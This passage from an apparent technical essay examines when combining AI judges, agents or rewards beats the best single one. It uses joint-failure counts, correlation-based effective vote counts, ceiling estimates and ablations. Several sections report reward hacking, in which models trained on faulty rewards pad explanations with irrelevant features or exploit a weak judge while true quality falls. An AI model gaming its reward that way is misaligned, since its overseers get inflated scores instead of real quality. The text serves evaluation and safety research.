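The best single agent is often hard to beat. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten panels of three from its five best AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, and the best judge alone was right 89.55% of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed all 455 groups of three from 15 language models. On hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a vote among three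 different models beat a vote among three answers from the best of the three by an average of 2.7 points.

*Adapter Thickets* (2026) kept such a comparison fair by using the same total computation on both sides. It divided one pool of mathematics problems into separate parts, trained a small add-on to a language model on each part, and compared the add-ons' combined vote with repeated votes from one add-on trained on the whole pool. The combined vote was better. On three of the four base models, the single add-on's majority vote was worse than the untrained model's. The separately trained add-ons used different data but the same reward.

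Chance can also make agents look more complementary than they are. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of a model with different random seeds and had each copy answer each of 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy was right in at least 10% of its attempts. Choosing the best copy for each problem in hindsight seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy.

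They then pooled the 80 answers to each problem and split them at random into five groups of 16, which removed any real difference between the copies. Choosing the best random group still gave an average gain of 9.6 points. When they chose the best copy using half of its answers and scored it on the other half, the gain was only 2.0 points. Voting, mixing, routing and weight averaging produced no detectable improvement. A builder can run both checks on stored answers before spending anything on an arbitrator.

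### Count joint failures

A joint failure is a decision on which every agent is wrong. In the invented example below, three agents each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and each is wrong on 100. The second column shows what to expect if their errors are independent, and the remaining columns show two groups whose errors are not.

| | Independent | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 1 | 40 | 0 |
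| Exactly two wrong | 27 | 0 | 120 |
| Exactly one wrong | 243 | 180 | 60 |
| Errors by majority vote | 28 | 40 | 120 |
| Correlation between two agents' errors | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In group 1, no method of choosing among the three answers can bring the error rate below 4%, because all three agents are wrong on 40 decisions. The majority vote already reaches that limit, so a better arbitrator would not help. To go lower, the builder has to change the agents' objectives.

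Group 2 has the opposite problem. At least one agent is right on every decision, yet the vote makes more errors than any agent does alone. A better aggregation rule could help, provided something in the situation shows which agent to trust. The correlation between agents is the same in both groups, so the builder can't use it to determine which problem they have.

If 40 of 1,000 sampled decisions are joint failures, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2.9% to 5.4%. Even if the builder finds none, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Reading the joint failures one by one also helps, because a mistake in the answer key looks the same as an error that every agent made.

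The 4% limit applies only to rules that choose one of the agents' answers. In the four-option example, all three agents choose an exploit, which is a joint failure, but averaging their scores still selects A. For rules that use scores or rankings, the limit comes from decisions where every agent prefers the same bad option to all the good ones, as with option C, so the builder should count those too.

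If agents that act over many steps each ran alone, they would reach different situations, so their mistakes would not be comparable. The builder can instead save the situations that the combined system reaches and record what every agent would do in each. In a simulator, the builder can then try each proposed action and count it as wrong if it reduces the true reward by more than a set amount.

### Nine judges with the same blind spots

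Kohli made this kind of count for the panel of nine language models mentioned earlier. Each test item has two sentences, and the models had to judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items.

To estimate the number of independent votes, Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between the marks for all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of votes then gives

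9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. A second method, which doesn't assume that all the pairs are about equally correlated, gave 2.16.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items, based on the product of the nine error rates, would be about 0.04. The judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51, since they were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those.

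Even judges with nothing else in common would make some of the same errors, because some items are harder than others. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed. He then simulated independent judges with the real judges' error rates at each level. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, and the real one 72.0%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were sorted into ten levels. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

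The panel barely beat its best member on this set (72.0% to 71.8%) and lost to it on three others. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall on any set.

The figure of 2.18 counts two judges who choose different wrong labels as making the same error, though in a vote those errors would partly offset each other. It also doesn't measure how serious an error is. Its interval accounts for the choice of items but not of judges, so another nine models could give a different number. The most common human label may not be correct when the sentences are ambiguous, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

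It also doesn't set a limit on accuracy. At least one judge was right on 229 of the 280 items that the panel's vote got wrong. But with only three labels to choose from, at least one of the nine judges will often be right by luck, and no arbitrator can tell a lucky answer from a well-founded one.

### The ceiling for 67 models

Chen measured the joint failure rate for a much larger pool. If all the models fail on a share β of the questions, any vote, router or other rule that selects one of their answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. The most it can gain over the best single model is therefore

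(1 − β) − accuracy of the best model.

A builder can calculate this from one set of graded answers before training an arbitrator. For group 1 in the invented example, the result is 96% − 90% = 6 percentage points.

The mathematics tests used 67 models from 21 providers. The programming test used 18 models, and the multiple-choice version of GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, used 52.

| Test | Questions all models got wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
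|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The last two rows show the effect of the answer format. Chen removed the options from the same science questions, so the models had to write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and joint failures rose from almost none to about one question in eight.

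Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. A multiple-choice test will therefore rarely record a joint failure, even on a question that no model can answer. The same applies to a large group of agents choosing which of four directions to move. A low joint failure rate is more informative when a lucky guess is unlikely, as with a whole plan or a long written answer. Five AI judges graded the written science answers, so grading errors may have affected that row.

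A low rate also doesn't mean that an arbitrator will reach the ceiling. On multiple-choice GPQA, the best model scored 84.6% and a perfect chooser would have scored 100%. Chen didn't train a router on those questions. On an easier mixture of tests, the best of four routers captured only 9% of the possible gain, and the interval included zero. Another router, a language model that read a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

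Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models put the ceiling too high. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the questions, but they all failed on 2.5 times as many (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

Chen's explanation is that all the models get the same few questions wrong. Suppose 5% of questions are like this and each model independently gets 10% of the rest wrong. Three models will all fail on 5.1% of the questions, and 67 models will still all fail on 5%. The statistical model doesn't include such questions, so the joint failure rate it predicts keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. In Chen's data, its predictions were accurate for pairs of models and got steadily worse for larger groups. The size of the gap is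 uncertain because it depends on so few questions. A builder who has graded answers can count joint failures directly instead of relying on the statistical model.

### Remove one agent at a time

The next step is to rerun the combination, leaving out one agent at a time. If the true score falls, the omitted agent was contributing something the others lacked. If the score doesn't change, that agent may be redundant. If it rises, the agent was probably weak or was adding votes to a mistake that others also made.

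In Kohli's panel, six of the nine removals raised accuracy. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges. The 95% interval for that gain is 0.1 to 2.6 points, and the gain is partly luck because it was the largest of nine differences, so a builder should confirm it on new decisions before dropping an agent.

If two agents are almost identical, removing either one alone may change nothing, even if the pair decides many votes. It therefore helps to remove groups of similar agents as well.

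The average score can also hide the failures an agent prevents. In the earlier example of overtaking a lorry, only one agent's reward penalised collisions. Removing that agent might raise the average score in a test with few dangerous moments, so the builder should check which kinds of failure appear without it, as well as how many.

### Search harder

A combination that works when it chooses among 16 options may fail with thousands. To check for this, the builder can generate one large set of options for each decision, then have the arbitrator choose from random subsets of increasing size. For a system that trains on the combined score, the equivalent is to save copies throughout training and test each one.

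At every level of search, the builder compares the combined score with the outside measure. The search has found a serious shared exploit if the combined score rises while the outside measure falls, but hasn't yet found one if both keep rising. The builder also runs this test on the best single agent. If the combination fails in the same way but only after more search, combining the agents has delayed the failure without removing the fault. The averaged evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* passed at first and failed only with longer training.

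Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it ranged from 15% to 28% and didn't grow. These figures are probably too low, since one outside judge's approval was enough to keep a criterion from counting as rejected.

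The training score under the weak judge was still at or near its highest at the end of training, but the outside judges' scores had peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450.

### Record abstentions and stalled episodes

An arbitrator can lower its error rate by abstaining on hard decisions. The builder should therefore report how often the arbitrator abstains and what is lost by using the fallback, and compare the arbitrator with the best single agent when that agent is allowed to abstain equally often. If Kohli's panel had answered only when all nine judges agreed, it would have answered 32% of the items and still been wrong on 9% of those.

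Stalled episodes should be counted separately, because a system that does nothing makes few visible mistakes. A stalled episode can be defined simply as one that reaches its time limit without progress on the true objective. If the agents learned with Q-learning and the arbitrator adds their values, the waiting fault may be the cause rather than the rewards. Retraining the agents to assume that the arbitrator stays in control would help distinguish these causes. If the stalling then stops, the rewards probably didn't cause it.

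### How close experiments have come to a direct test

Kohli and Chen tested models that judge sentences or answer questions. A direct test would be to train agents on deliberately different faulty rewards for one objective, combine their actions over many steps, and score the result with a known true objective. Published experiments have done parts of this.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) supplies the different rewards and the exact outside measure. Its models explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision and score an explanation by whether it cites them. The experimenters trained copies of one model on this true score and on seven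 kinds of faulty reward. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from different random seeds.

| Training reward | Final true score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | Better explanations |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.667, 0.639 | Cites irrelevant features |
| What share of the needed features does it cite? | 0.692 | Cites irrelevant features |
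| Is the stated decision right? | 0.714 | Full marks almost every time, so little left to learn from |
| Exact score with 15% random misreading of each feature | 0.678, 0.648 | Learns from noise |
| Exact score with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | Little harm |
| Exact score with similar features grouped | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or modest harm |
| AI judge reads the citations | 0.865 | Little harm |

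The rewards in the second and third rows use different formulas but can be exploited in the same way. An explanation that cites the three features that matter and five that don't gets full marks from both rewards but only about 0.55 from the exact score. Averaging the two rewards wouldn't help, because neither penalizes irrelevant features. Averaging is more likely to help with random misreading, because several checkers would misread different features. Both predictions are untested, because Arunkumar and colleagues didn't combine the rewards or the trained models. When they repeated the work with other software and models, the reward in the second row still led to padding, but the harm was much smaller.

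They also found a check that takes little work and can be run before training. They used each reward to score pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often the worse one scored higher. This happened 21% of the time for the reward in the second row, 13% for the third, and 50% for the fourth, which is no better than chance. Anyone building a merged reward could run the same check on it.

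Explaining a decision takes only one step. Dulberg and colleagues combined agents with different rewards over thousands of steps, but each reward correctly described a separate bodily need. Ecoffet and Lehman combined agents that held different ethical theories, and there was no agreed true objective to score the result against.

The Hungry Thirsty project proposed by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley has the closest design, but it would train only one agent on the whole list of rewards. It would cover every comparison described above if the experimenters also trained a separate agent on each reward, then added the agents' values or counted their votes.
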